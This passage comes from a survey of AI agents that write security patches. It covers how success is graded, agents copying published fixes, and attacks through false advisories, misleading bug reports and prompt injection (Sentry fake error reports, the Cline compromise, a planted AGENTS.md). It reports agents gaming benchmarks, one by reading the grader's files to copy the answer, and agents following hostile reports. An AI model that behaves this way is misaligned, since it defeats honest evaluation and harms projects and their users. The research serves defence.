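| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

Opus 4.7 would have scored 90% on a benchmark that only replayed the crash, but a third of the patches that passed that check failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests did not reveal this problem, and the oldest model scored highest on them.

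In the Northwestern researchers' results, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 17 percentage points between the oldest and the newest model, while the rate for stopping the crash rose by 12.5 points. The gain on the maintainers' tests is larger than the researchers suggest when they write that newer models improve only marginally on them.

Testing only whether a patch stops the original crash can also rank agents wrongly. In the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, the open-source agent OpenHands, running GPT-5, came fourth of 11 on that test but eighth under the full checks.

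Later checks catch fewer bad patches when the first check is better. In *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents and other repair tools on 100 Python flaws and accepted a patch only if it passed both a security test and the project's ordinary tests. The ordinary tests rejected 15 of the 119 patches that had passed the security test, or about one in eight. That is much less than the third in the Northwestern study, probably because the security tests in *Vul4Py* came from the maintainers' own fixes. People then read the 104 remaining patches and judged 98 equivalent to the developers' fixes.

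In 1Password's data, the same set of patches has several success rates, depending on how success is defined. Its researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws. Each model made 20 attempts at each flaw with every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working: a single try, repeated tries with a checking tool, and free exploration. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent seemed to have looked for the official fix, then sorted the other 6,080 by outcome.

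In 26.0% of cases, the patch closed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% closed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% failed to close the flaw, added a new one, or did both. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, most of these (49.3% of all patches) left at least one route to the flaw open without adding a new flaw, 2.3% closed the old flaw but added a new one, and 2.2% left the old flaw and added another.

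Anyone who cares only about security could put the success rate at 46%, close to GPT-5.5's 50% on CVE-Bench. If the fix must also last, the rate is lower than 26%, because 1Password counted only 17% of patches as robust fixes. More than a third of the patches that closed a flaw blocked the path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a Java framework, both models often neutralised certain characters in user input before passing it to an unsafe evaluator. The proper fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so it doesn't matter which characters the input contains.

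### What the agent knows and can do

The Northwestern researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.0 twice on all 112 bugs, once with the exact commands for building and testing each project and once without them. Providing the commands raised the share of C and C++ bugs where the crash was stopped from 72% to 92%. The rates hardly changed for Go and Rust, which have standard build commands that a model can guess.

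The 20 points represent five bugs out of 25, from one run in each condition, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The commands improved the quality of the fixes much less, with the number of C and C++ bugs whose patches passed the maintainers' tests rising only from seven to nine. An agent that can build the project can confirm that the crash has stopped, but it still can't confirm that the program does what the maintainers wanted.

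The effect of giving agents the proof-of-concept input also depended on its form. For the Go bugs, it was a short program that called the vulnerable function. With access to it, the agents stopped 95% of the crashes instead of 69%, but their pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. For the C and C++ bugs, the input was mostly an opaque file, and supplying it changed neither rate. The bug report already contained a trace of the crash, so the file probably added little information.

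In CVE-Bench, Gatti Pinheiro varied the description of the flaw instead. (A larger benchmark of 509 flaws has the same name.) GPT-5.5 fixed 12 of the 20 flaws when given the full advisory. It fixed 8 when the description covered what an attacker could do but not where the flaw was, and 10 when the description gave the file and function name but only a hint of what was wrong. The best published score from this benchmark is therefore 60% for the advisory runs alone, or 50% across all three conditions.

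Some of 1Password's prompts were wrong about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. The rate of clean fixes was 15% with wrong guidance and 31% with carefully checked guidance. The 26% figure averages over this mixture, so the 31% is more relevant to a team that trusts its reports. The wrong guidance was meant to represent ordinary mistakes, but someone could also supply it deliberately.

The success rate with correct guidance is less certain than the other figures. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, quotes 65.0% from the August version of the paper. 1Password's revised account gives 31% without explaining the difference. The difference affects what to fix first, because at 65% better reports would solve much of the problem, while at 31% most patches go wrong even when the report is right.

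#### Tools and time

An agent can also fail because it runs out of turns. CVE-Bench gave each agent 20 turns and no shell, the command line developers normally use to run code. GPT-5.5 made no edits in more than a quarter of its runs. On a flaw in an Auth0 login component, it opened the right file on its third turn. The fix was a two-line check that the user's email address was verified. But the model attributed the problem to a more general component, read about 1,400 lines of it, and ran out of turns without making a change.

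In another run, on a library that parses web forms, the agent worked out that the program needed limits on the number and size of headers. It declared those limits on its last turn, before it could make the parser apply them. More time would probably have helped some runs like this. It would not have helped GPT-5.4-mini with a flaw in JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks. That model found the right file but tightened the wrong exemption in a security check, and its change passed every existing test.

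Two models from the company Poolside kept trying to use a shell that CVE-Bench didn't provide, in 13 and 9 of their 60 runs. Gatti Pinheiro takes this as a sign that Poolside trained them for a richer set of tools. If so, their scores of 32% and 33% understate what they could do in their usual setting.

Bui and colleagues found a much larger effect from the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41 of the 100 flaws when it ran in OpenHands. When it simply received a prompt and returned a patch, it repaired 4, even though the prompt listed the lines that the human fix had changed. No other model did better with a prompt alone. The ability to run code and revise a patch therefore increased the number of repairs about tenfold.

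1Password left both agents at their default settings, which were medium effort for GPT-5.5 and high effort for Opus 4.8. An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. The company has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the agents back. That is plausible, but spending more may not help much, since a budget five times as large barely raised the scores in the benchmark by Shen and colleagues.

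### Which flaws the researchers chose

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the August version of 1Password's paper, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet sought hard cases by choosing only flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or paths through the code. The flaws were in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI, and their average severity was 9.1 out of 10. These are the flaws defenders most want to fix quickly, but they aren't typical.

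By contrast, Gatti Pinheiro's filters made CVE-Bench easier by excluding very large repositories, fixes that mix Python with compiled languages, and fixes that require much redesign. About half its flaws are injection problems, such as SQL injection. The same agent might well fix half of the flaws in CVE-Bench but only a quarter of 1Password's.

The Northwestern bugs came from projects that build and run their tests in under half an hour and whose maintainers had added a test with the fix. The researchers acknowledge that such projects are probably better maintained than most. An agent may find a well-maintained codebase easier to work in, but the project's tests are also more likely to expose a bad patch.

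The number of flaws tested matters more than the number of patches when estimating how well a model will handle new flaws. 1Password's 6,080 patches measure quite precisely how two models handle six flaws, but they are a much weaker guide to other flaws because the rate of clean fixes varied a great deal among the six. CVE-Bench has 20 flaws, which is still a small number. If they were a random sample, a score of 12 out of 20 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

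1Password also has no human baseline, because nobody gave developers the same flaws, prompts and time limits. The 26% therefore can't show that agents are worse than people at this work. flyingpenguin points to two cases in the paper where the maintainers' first fix was defective, one in the Linux kernel and one in the web server freenginx. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a reason not to assume that people would have scored close to 100%.

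### Mistakes in the grading

1Password had the models grade the 6,000 patches because reading them all was impractical. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, starting fresh, and another from the other model. The researchers averaged the two grades because the models judged their own patches differently from each other's. According to flyingpenguin, the August paper reports that the automatic grades matched its authors' own review only 65.9% of the time.

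For two of the six flaws, grading mistakes made the agents look better than they were. The researchers had told the graders to treat the official fix as correct. The first official fix for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in the next change. The researchers compared the patches with the corrected code and found 248 that repeated the error. The graders had caught 24 of them. If the other 224 count as new vulnerabilities, the share of all patches that introduced one rises from 4.5% to about 8%. For the Chrome flaw, roughly 40% of the patches that took the right general approach had moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

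flyingpenguin calls the whole report disinformation. This goes too far, since the paper itself is the source for nearly all of these criticisms. The fair complaint is that 1Password's announcement gave the 26% without the error rate of the grading, and news coverage followed it.

The hypothesis is another weak point. Mierczuk and colleagues wrote in August that they had expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. In its revised account, 1Password states that the team had expected more than 67% of the patches to succeed. These predictions are nearly opposite, and the second makes the result look more surprising.

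1Password sells security software and used this paper to launch a research unit, so an alarming result was good publicity. Its critics aren't all neutral either. Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading, according to Hussain (2026) in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, but 1Password's paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, a programme Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also says the paper overlooks earlier research such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. In 1Password's favour, it has published its grading software and every patch, including the 400 it excluded, so anyone can redo the grading.

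#### Correct fixes marked wrong

Grading by tests can also produce the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct fix. Gatti Pinheiro had planned to use the maintainers' tests for CVE-Bench but found that many fixes came without any. Claude Sonnet therefore wrote the tests, working from the advisory, the vulnerable code and the official fix. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. This shows that the test accepts the official fix, but it may reject other correct fixes.

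Five of the 20 tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the official one. Correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four runs out of 60. The order of the models stayed the same, but the lead of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano over the two Poolside models became statistically significant.

Some official fixes also looked insufficient to Gatti Pinheiro, and others introduced another vulnerability. A test based on an incomplete fix may accept an equally incomplete patch, so the remaining errors in CVE-Bench could make measured success rates too high or too low.

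The Northwestern researchers found that some correct fixes were graded as failures for reasons unrelated to the patch. While fixing a flaw in the web framework Fiber, an agent rewrote a test to cover the new behaviour, as instructed. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the two sets of edits conflicted when the grading system tried to insert the maintainers' version, and the system recorded a failed patch. Such conflicts appeared in up to about 32% of cases in one full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

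A less visible fault slowed the agents. Claude Code sends each shell command to a smaller model for a safety check before running it. The test system had no connection to that model, so each command started about 120 seconds late. Agents working on large projects, which need many commands, could run out of time, and anyone reading only the scores would have blamed the model being tested. The researchers noticed the fault because the same commands ran faster by hand.

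Even when everything runs properly, a maintainer's test can be so narrow that it rejects a sound fix with a different design. The Northwestern researchers therefore treat the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on patch quality. Patch quality could still be lower than the pass rate suggests, because a test can also miss a flaw that the patch leaves behind.

### Agents that look up the answer

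Most benchmarks use old flaws, for which somebody has already published a fix. An agent that finds it can score well without working anything out. The Northwestern researchers describe three cases, all with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5:

- With web search switched on, the agent spent its first four actions on a flaw in a Go compression library fetching web pages. The fourth page was the official fix. The agent cited it when reporting success.
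- A bug report for bluemonday, a tool that removes dangerous code from web pages, mentioned that an old problem had returned. The agent searched the project's history for the old problem, found a change that matched the official fix, and copied it almost line for line.
- In an early version of the test system, the agent could read the grader's files. It found the official patch for a flaw in PHP's debugger and reproduced it exactly.

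The researchers point out that a good developer would search the history. Outside a benchmark, an agent that finds a published fix for a flaw should normally use it. But a score obtained this way doesn't predict how the agent will handle a flaw nobody has fixed.

The researchers responded by disabling the web tools, deleting each project's history and keeping the grader's files out of the agent's reach. They warn that an agent with a shell may still be able to download the fix. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed blocks network access at the machine level, and six leave the full project history in place.

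1Password's team wanted flaws too recent for a model to have learned the solutions in training, Hoodlet told Bressers (2026) in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The oldest flaw had become public on March 26, 2026, less than two months before the work began. A fix for each was already online, so the team also had a model check the record of every attempt for signs that the agent had looked it up. The model flagged 400 attempts, about 6%, which the team excluded. This probably lowered the success rate, since Mierczuk and colleagues found that cheating tends to raise it. Any lookups the model missed would still be in the results.

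Gatti Pinheiro prevented agents in CVE-Bench from searching for the official fix by confining them to the project's folder and giving them no shell or web access. This is the simplest of the three methods and needs no judge, but it removes tools that an agent would have in normal use.

None of these measures stops a model from reproducing a fix from its training data. To check for memorisation, Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches for 300 known flaws with the developers' own. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, with 60% of the weight on the changed lines and 40% on the structure of the surrounding code. They counted any patch scoring above 0.75 as probably memorised. On average, 25% of the agents' patches passed that threshold, compared with 11% when the same models were given only the vulnerable code and couldn't explore the project.

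The researchers suspect that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the old patch. It could instead help the model find the right fix, and a missing size check may have only one natural fix. The 25% is therefore best read as an upper limit on this kind of copying. For their own benchmark, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of each program and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fitted. The share of suspiciously similar patches fell to almost zero.

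### Results for newer models

The models in all three main studies date from before August 2026, and few results have been published for later ones so far. The closest is Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, which covers a model that Anthropic released in November. On Endor Labs' coding tasks, 64.8% of the solutions passed the functional tests but only 36.9% passed the security tests, so at least 27.9% worked but were insecure. Fable 5.2 did no better on security than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, though it cost 72% less and finished in a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 7.2.

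Endor Labs removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the official fix from training, so memorization remains a problem with the newest models. Its tasks include work other than vulnerability repair, and the company sells tools for securing AI-written code. The result gives some reason to doubt that the newest models have closed the gap between working code and secure code, but it is not a substitute for repeating the three studies.

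*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that buyers ask a vendor whether a patch had to do more than stop the crash to count as a success, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what the prompt told it about building the code, and how the vendor counted timeouts. Based on similar questions about the published results, the last column of the table shows whether each figure probably overstates or understates the chance that a current agent would correctly fix a typical new flaw.

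| Study | What it tested | Definition of success | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, crash only | 112 old bugs in C/C++, Go and Rust; Claude Opus 4.7 | The known input no longer causes a crash | 90% | Much too high: ignores other routes and broken behaviour |
| Northwestern, maintainers' tests | The same patches | Passes the tests written for the official fix | 61% | Either way: models may remember old fixes, but narrow tests can reject good ones |
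| 1Password | Six complex, recent flaws; GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Closes the flaw with no harmful side effects, as graded by the two models | 26% | Probably too low: hard cases, some wrong guidance, default settings. Missed defects push the other way |
| CVE-Bench | 20 Python flaws with compact fixes; GPT-5.5 | Passes hidden security tests and existing tests | 50%, or 60% with the full advisory | Either way: few turns and no shell, but simpler fixes |
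| Bui and colleagues | 100 Python flaws from 2017 to 2025; OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | Passes the maintainers' security test and ordinary tests | 41% | Probably too low: an old model, though it may remember some fixes |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 relocated C/C++ flaws; the three best agents | Survives new crashing inputs, passes tests and matches a correct version's output | 57–59% | Probably too low: includes only flaws whose cause lies outside the crash trace |
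| Team Atlanta | 63 planted flaws in C and Java; ten agent configurations | Passes automatic checks and human review | 57–71% | Probably too high: planted flaws may be easier than real ones |
| Endor Labs | Coding tasks, not only repairs; Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | Passes security tests | 37% | Unclear: a different kind of task |

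## False and hostile advisories and bug reports

In most of those tests, the agent received a true description of the flaw. In 1Password's study, wrong guidance halved the rate of clean fixes. Agents in ordinary use also get wrong information, some of it given by mistake and some meant to mislead them. How far an agent can work alone therefore depends partly on how often the information it gets is false and whether it can detect this.

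### Honest mistakes

An advisory normally tells users which version of a package contains the fix. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) checked whether those fixes worked for packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. They collected advisories for four serious kinds of flaw, such as those that let an attacker run commands, and obtained or wrote an attack for each one they could reproduce. Of the advisories with a working attack, 947 listed a patched version. The patch blocked the attack in 812 cases, and in 41 the patched version would not install or was no longer available. In the remaining 94, about one in ten of the versions they could run, the attack still worked.

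Some of these 94 probably have a simple explanation, such as an advisory that names the wrong version when a later release did fix the flaw. The researchers therefore repeated the attacks on the latest release of each package. Two packages were still vulnerable, although every advisory about them lists that release as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000. The researchers are reporting both privately and have not named them. The true number of bad fixes may be higher, because a patch that blocks the tested attack can still allow other attacks.

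If an advisory wrongly lists a version as fixed, an agent that updates a project to that version can easily repeat the mistake. If the advisory includes a working attack, the agent can catch the mistake by running the attack again after the update. Otherwise, the agent may close the report with the flaw still in place.

Advisories can also be wrong about the type of flaw they describe. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels flaws by type, using a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to compare the labels of 15,556 open-source flaws with the advisories, patches and code. The tool rated about half the labels as exact matches to the evidence, another 31% as defensible, and 3.6% (564 labels) as contradicting it. The researchers read all 564 and confirmed 434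 as errors, but did not read the labels that the tool had passed. The tool probably missed some errors, since it judged only 90 of 100 labels correctly in a separate trial.

In one case, the database labels a flaw as exposure of sensitive information, but the fault was in the encryption, which could use a supposedly unique number twice with the same key. This lets an attacker work out a secret and forge messages. An agent that trusted the label might look for where the program reveals data and never examine how it generates those numbers. Four in five of the confirmed errors put the flaw in the wrong family of weaknesses. Labels were no more accurate for critical flaws than for medium-severity ones, and the share of contradictory labels has risen from 1–3% in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% since 2021.

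Nong and colleagues did not test whether a wrong label leads an agent to write a worse patch. The effect may be small, because an agent usually also has the description and the code. A wrong account of the cause, like the ones in 1Password's prompts, should do more damage than a wrong label.

A bug report can also be out of date by the time an agent reads it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 tasks in which the reported bug had already been fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it. Telling them to reproduce the bug first reduced these needless edits, but it also tended to make them stop when an earlier fix was only partial and the code still needed a patch.

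*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a similar test and a possible reason for this behaviour. Benchmarks usually score the patches that agents submit, so an agent gets no credit for correctly leaving the code alone. A needless edit is mostly a nuisance in ordinary code, but in code that enforces security it can disable a working check.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

A planted instruction, or prompt injection, is a command to do something outside the agent's task, such as running a stranger's program. A planted fact is a false statement about the software, for example about which component is at fault. An agent that accepts a planted fact can do what its operator asked and still produce the wrong patch.

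Planted instructions have already worked on agents at real companies. In June 2026, Tenet Security described an attack that uses fake error reports to make coding agents run an outsider's code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the reports arrive through Sentry, a service that collects errors from running programs and accepts them from anyone who has a project's identifier. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed identifiers, and that agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Sentry has since added a content filter.

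Limiting the agent's access reduces the harm from malicious commands in an advisory or bug report but does little against a false claim. A filter that looks for commands will also miss a false claim that contains no commands, so a person or the agent itself has to check whether the claim is true.

### When an agent can check a false claim

Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied when AI agents reject false security claims in *Poisoned Playbooks*. The agents analysed flaws and planned how to exploit them but did not write patches, so the results apply to remediation agents only by analogy.

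The agents used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents, here 8,651 security write-ups, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The targets were 11 practice challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed program, and 11 real vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. For each target, the researchers supplied one write-up containing a false claim and counted an agent as misled if its plan depended on something found only in that write-up. They used two generations of Anthropic's Claude and repeated some of the challenges with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

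They explain the results by the evidence available to the agent. A claim is at level 1 if the material in front of the agent, such as source code and settings, is enough to confirm or refute it. It is at level 2 if that material is not enough but the model's knowledge from training allows a reliable judgement. All other claims are at level 3. The table applies these levels to false statements about the image library.

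| Level | What could refute the claim | Invented example | How the agents in the study responded to such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code in front of the agent | "The thumbnail function has its own memory" | Almost always rejected them |
| 2 | The model's general knowledge | "C stops any program that writes past the end of an array" | Newer models rejected some that older ones accepted |
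| 3 | Only facts about other components, or about how the software runs elsewhere | "The phone maker's build leaves out the optional block" | Almost always accepted them |

The same pattern holds for the real vulnerabilities. Three of them, including the Log4Shell flaw in a Java logging library, are so well documented that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims. The other eight became public after its training data ended, and it accepted the false claims about seven of them. An earlier model had also accepted the claim about the eighth, a flaw in the Redis database, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it.

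Better models therefore help at level 2, but they help little at level 3 because they don't have the evidence that would refute the claim. This is a problem for remediation, since models have the least information about new vulnerabilities, which are the ones people most want to patch quickly.

The claims that agents accepted led some to dismiss a real flaw, some to pursue a route that did not exist, and others to reason wrongly about a flaw whose type they had identified correctly. A remediation agent that made the same mistakes might close a genuine report, edit the wrong function, or write a fix that doesn't work.

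The seven out of seven result is partly circular, because the researchers assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities based partly on whether the agent had accepted the claim. Level 3 claims are therefore partly defined as claims that agents accept. The Redis claim, for example, is at level 2 because the newer model rejected it. A stronger test would fix the levels before running the agents.

The conditions also favoured the false claims. In some runs, the researchers handed the false write-up directly to the agent, and in others they removed correct write-ups that could have competed with it. On one challenge, Claude accepted the false claim when it received the write-up directly, but rejected it in a full run after finding code that contradicted it.

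None of the agents tried to check a level 3 claim by finding out a component's exact version or running the component. A remediation agent that can build and run the project might do so, which would move some claims from level 3 to level 1. For example, it could watch what the image library does with the optional block on its own machine, although it still couldn't see what a phone maker had compiled.

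Park and colleagues tested two defences. The first was an instruction to separate claims the agent could verify from those it could not. On five challenges with level 3 claims, this cut acceptance from 100% to zero or close to it. The agents set the claims aside as unverified, without learning that they were false, and went back to the source code, so the instruction works only when the agent has a reliable source to use instead. The second defence, retrieving several documents and comparing them, helped only when a correct one existed. The researchers didn't test either defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

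They recommend that an agent seek more evidence, or hand the decision to a person, when its plan depends mainly on a claim it can't check. A remediation agent following this advice would treat a crash it has reproduced as evidence, but would treat an outsider's explanation of the crash as a guess until it has tested that explanation.

### Misleading bug reports

Two other studies did test agents that write patches. The first, *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026), began in May 2025. It tested SWE-agent, an open-source repair agent running Claude Sonnet 4, on 51 misleading bug reports about private copies of five well-known Python projects. The agent wrote a patch every time, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

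Thirteen of the 51 reports were meant only to waste reviewers' time and computing power, and all 13 succeeded. The other 38 were meant to damage security, and 33 of them (87%) succeeded. The agent undid a fix for an earlier vulnerability in 13 of 14 attempts.

The defences caught some of the attacks. The best filter, a small OpenAI model that read each report before the agent did, flagged 24 of the 51 reports. None of the ready-made safety filters from Meta and IBM caught more than five. The projects' own tests failed on 12 of the agent's patches, and CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, flagged none. Review comments from GitHub's Copilot pointed to a security problem in 30 patches, but it gave only one of those warnings prominently and with high confidence. The other warnings would help only if a person read them and recognised what they meant.

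The best filter also raised false alarms on three of 100 genuine reports. Even this low rate is a problem because most projects receive far more honest reports than hostile ones. If one report in 100 were hostile, the filter would flag about six honest reports for every hostile one it caught. Another OpenAI model raised false alarms on 34 of the same genuine reports, which would make it useless in practice.

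Attackers also spend less than defenders. Generating a misleading report cost less than a tenth of a cent, while checking it with the best filter cost about a quarter of a cent and running the repair agent cost 87 cents on average.

#### The larger test

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 750 misleading reports to a simple repair agent running three different models. The reports were based on 150 real bugs in Python projects, with five reports per bug, each aimed at a different kind of vulnerability. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the patch fixed the real bug, passed the project's tests and contained the vulnerability the attacker wanted.

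By this measure, 52.5% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% against MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% against DeepSeek-R, an average of 51.7%. Including patches that failed the tests raises the average to 78%. That figure is the better comparison with the 90% in the earlier study, which did not require patches to pass any tests, so the difference between 90% and 51.7% is not evidence that agents have become much harder to fool.

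The tests stopped a third of the harmful patches, apparently because those patches failed to repair the original bug or broke something else, not because they contained the planted vulnerability. With GPT-5-Mini, 64% of the patches that contained the vulnerability passed the tests, as did 64% of all the patches it wrote for the misleading reports. For each of the other two models, the two rates are within about one percentage point of each other.

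Trad and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks. A model that read only the report classified it correctly 62% of the time on average, even with a list of warning signs to look for. Static analysis of the patches was 39% accurate, and a model that read the patch and those results was 55% accurate. Giving a model the report, the patch and the static analysis raised the average to 65.9%. The best of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%.

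| | Przymus and colleagues | Trad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports | 51 | 750 |
| Patches containing the attacker's change | 90% | 78% on average |
| Patches that also fixed the bug and passed the tests | No comparable figure | 51.7% on average |
| Filtering the reports | Best filter caught 47% | 62% accurate on average |
| Static analysis of the patches | Caught none | 39% accurate on average |
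| AI review of the patches | Raised a security concern about 59% | 55% accurate on average |
| Combined detection | Caught 69% with the best filter, 73% with all filters | 65.9% accurate on average, 75.8% at best |

The two columns measure detection differently. Przymus and colleagues give the share of attacks caught, while accuracy also counts harmless cases correctly let through. An accuracy of 39% would be worse than tossing a coin if half the cases were harmless, but most of the test cases were probably hostile. A detector that missed many of them would have low accuracy even if it never raised a false alarm. In a real project, where nearly every report is harmless, the same detector could have a very different accuracy.

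The researchers sampled 600 attacks that the combined detectors had missed and had another model sort the judges' explanations. In 359 cases, the judge had mistaken the harmful part for an ordinary bug fix or feature. In 161, it had looked for an open statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker would not supply.

### How far the attack rates apply

The three models in the larger test were small or mid-sized. Trad and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by trying Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had fooled all three. The attack succeeded in 85.4% of these cases, and they suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more faithfully.

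That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Opus 4.5 was tested only on the 206 most effective reports. It failed on about 176 of them. Its failure rate over all 750 reports could be anywhere from 23%, if it resisted the other 544, to 96%, if it fell for all of them. So the experiment can't show whether Opus 4.5 is easier or harder to fool than the smaller models, but it does show that a large model can accept many misleading reports that also fool small ones. Anthropic had released several newer Opus models by the time the study appeared, and their resistance to these reports is unknown.

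The researchers' selection of reports also raises the 51.7%, because they kept only reports that had already worked on another agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. On an older set of hostile reports, the same three models produced successful attacks only 19% to 26% of the time. The 51.7% is therefore too high as an estimate for hostile reports in general, but it may be about right for a patient attacker, who can also test reports on a private agent before sending them. Przymus and colleagues included all the reports they generated, though they had developed their methods on one of the five projects.

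Both studies also left out the maintainer who would normally decide whether to merge the patch. Przymus and colleagues had an experienced developer and a security specialist read their reports. Most looked plausible at first glance, but the researchers concluded that people could stop the majority on closer inspection. Reports that wasted time or attacked an earlier security fix were harder to stop. This is encouraging for projects that review patches, although a maintainer with a long queue may never look that closely, and auto-merge removes human review entirely.

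Finally, most of these reports were written as ordinary bug reports, whereas a remediation agent could accept only vulnerability reports that include a working proof-of-concept input. That rule would exclude many invented flaws, but it would be less useful against the reports in the larger test, because the bugs behind them were real and an agent could reproduce them. A stricter rule would allow automatic patching only for reports generated by the project's own fuzzer. This would remove the outsider's explanation altogether, but someone other than the agent would have to handle every flaw reported by a person.

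Przymus and colleagues also suggest rules that restrict what a patch may do, whatever the report claims. For example, a project could forbid an agent to undo an earlier security fix. They did not test this rule, but it addresses an attack that worked 13 times out of 14. An ordinary program could enforce part of it by comparing each patch with the project's past security fixes. The rule would sometimes block a legitimate change, which a maintainer could then approve.

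### Known cases

As of early December 2026, no poisoned advisory is publicly known to have misled a remediation agent in real use. The closest incidents involved planted instructions and other kinds of agent.

In February 2026, an attacker reportedly used prompt injection against an AI agent that sorted incoming issues for Cline, a popular coding tool, but did not write patches. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker obtained publishing credentials, and someone then used one to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another program without users' consent. The release was available for about eight hours. Cline described the installed program as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that the exact method of the credential theft has not been publicly confirmed.

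*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports a case involving an instruction file rather than an advisory. In October, the company Forever Security found the file in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. The company stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file had got there.

The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Remediation agents are new, and people still review most of their patches. A successful attack that used a false claim might also pass for an honest mistake. To identify it as an attack, investigators would have to trace the patch back to the report and then show that the person who sent the report had lied. The mistaken report to curl came from a scanner and was made in good faith, but a hostile stranger could have sent the same text.

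## Whether reviewers catch what the agent gets wrong

A maintainer who reads a patch closely can stop a bad one, whether the agent made its own mistake or acted on a false report. But people often check a machine's work less than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer with this bias may approve a bad patch despite having the knowledge to spot it and the authority to reject it, because the machine seems to have checked it already.

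### Why security patches are easy to approve

The patch that makes the image decoder stop writing at 300 bytes adds perhaps one condition, which a maintainer can read in seconds. Many real fixes are as short. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, sampled 250 past fixes for common kinds of vulnerability, and more than half changed five lines or fewer. They sampled only fixes to a single file, so security fixes in general are probably somewhat longer. But most of what the reviewer needs to check is in the code around the patch. For example, the decoder's new condition looks sensible unless the maintainer remembers that the thumbnail function fills the same row.

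Security fixes are also urgent. If one is in a public pull request, attackers can study it while the maintainer reviews it. Every extra hour of checking obviously delays the fix, and it has no visible benefit unless the patch turns out to be wrong.

The agent usually explains its patch. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), people are prone to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions without verifying them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including descriptions of changes the agent never made. Those requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, so reviewers probably noticed a problem. It is harder to catch a description that matches the code but wrongly claims the code fixes the vulnerability.

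Finally, the agent's patch arrives with its tests passing, which may make reviewers less careful. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents repeated logic already in the project nearly twice as often as people did, yet reviewers reacted to the agents' pull requests with fewer negative emotions. One explanation it offers is that reviewers become less vigilant when code looks plausible and passes its tests, but this is a guess, because the study measured the tone of comments and not vigilance. An eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, summarised in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct evidence. Reviewers in that study looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a patch was automated. With a security fix, this means they look more at the tests that had already missed the flaw.

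### Experiments on reviewers

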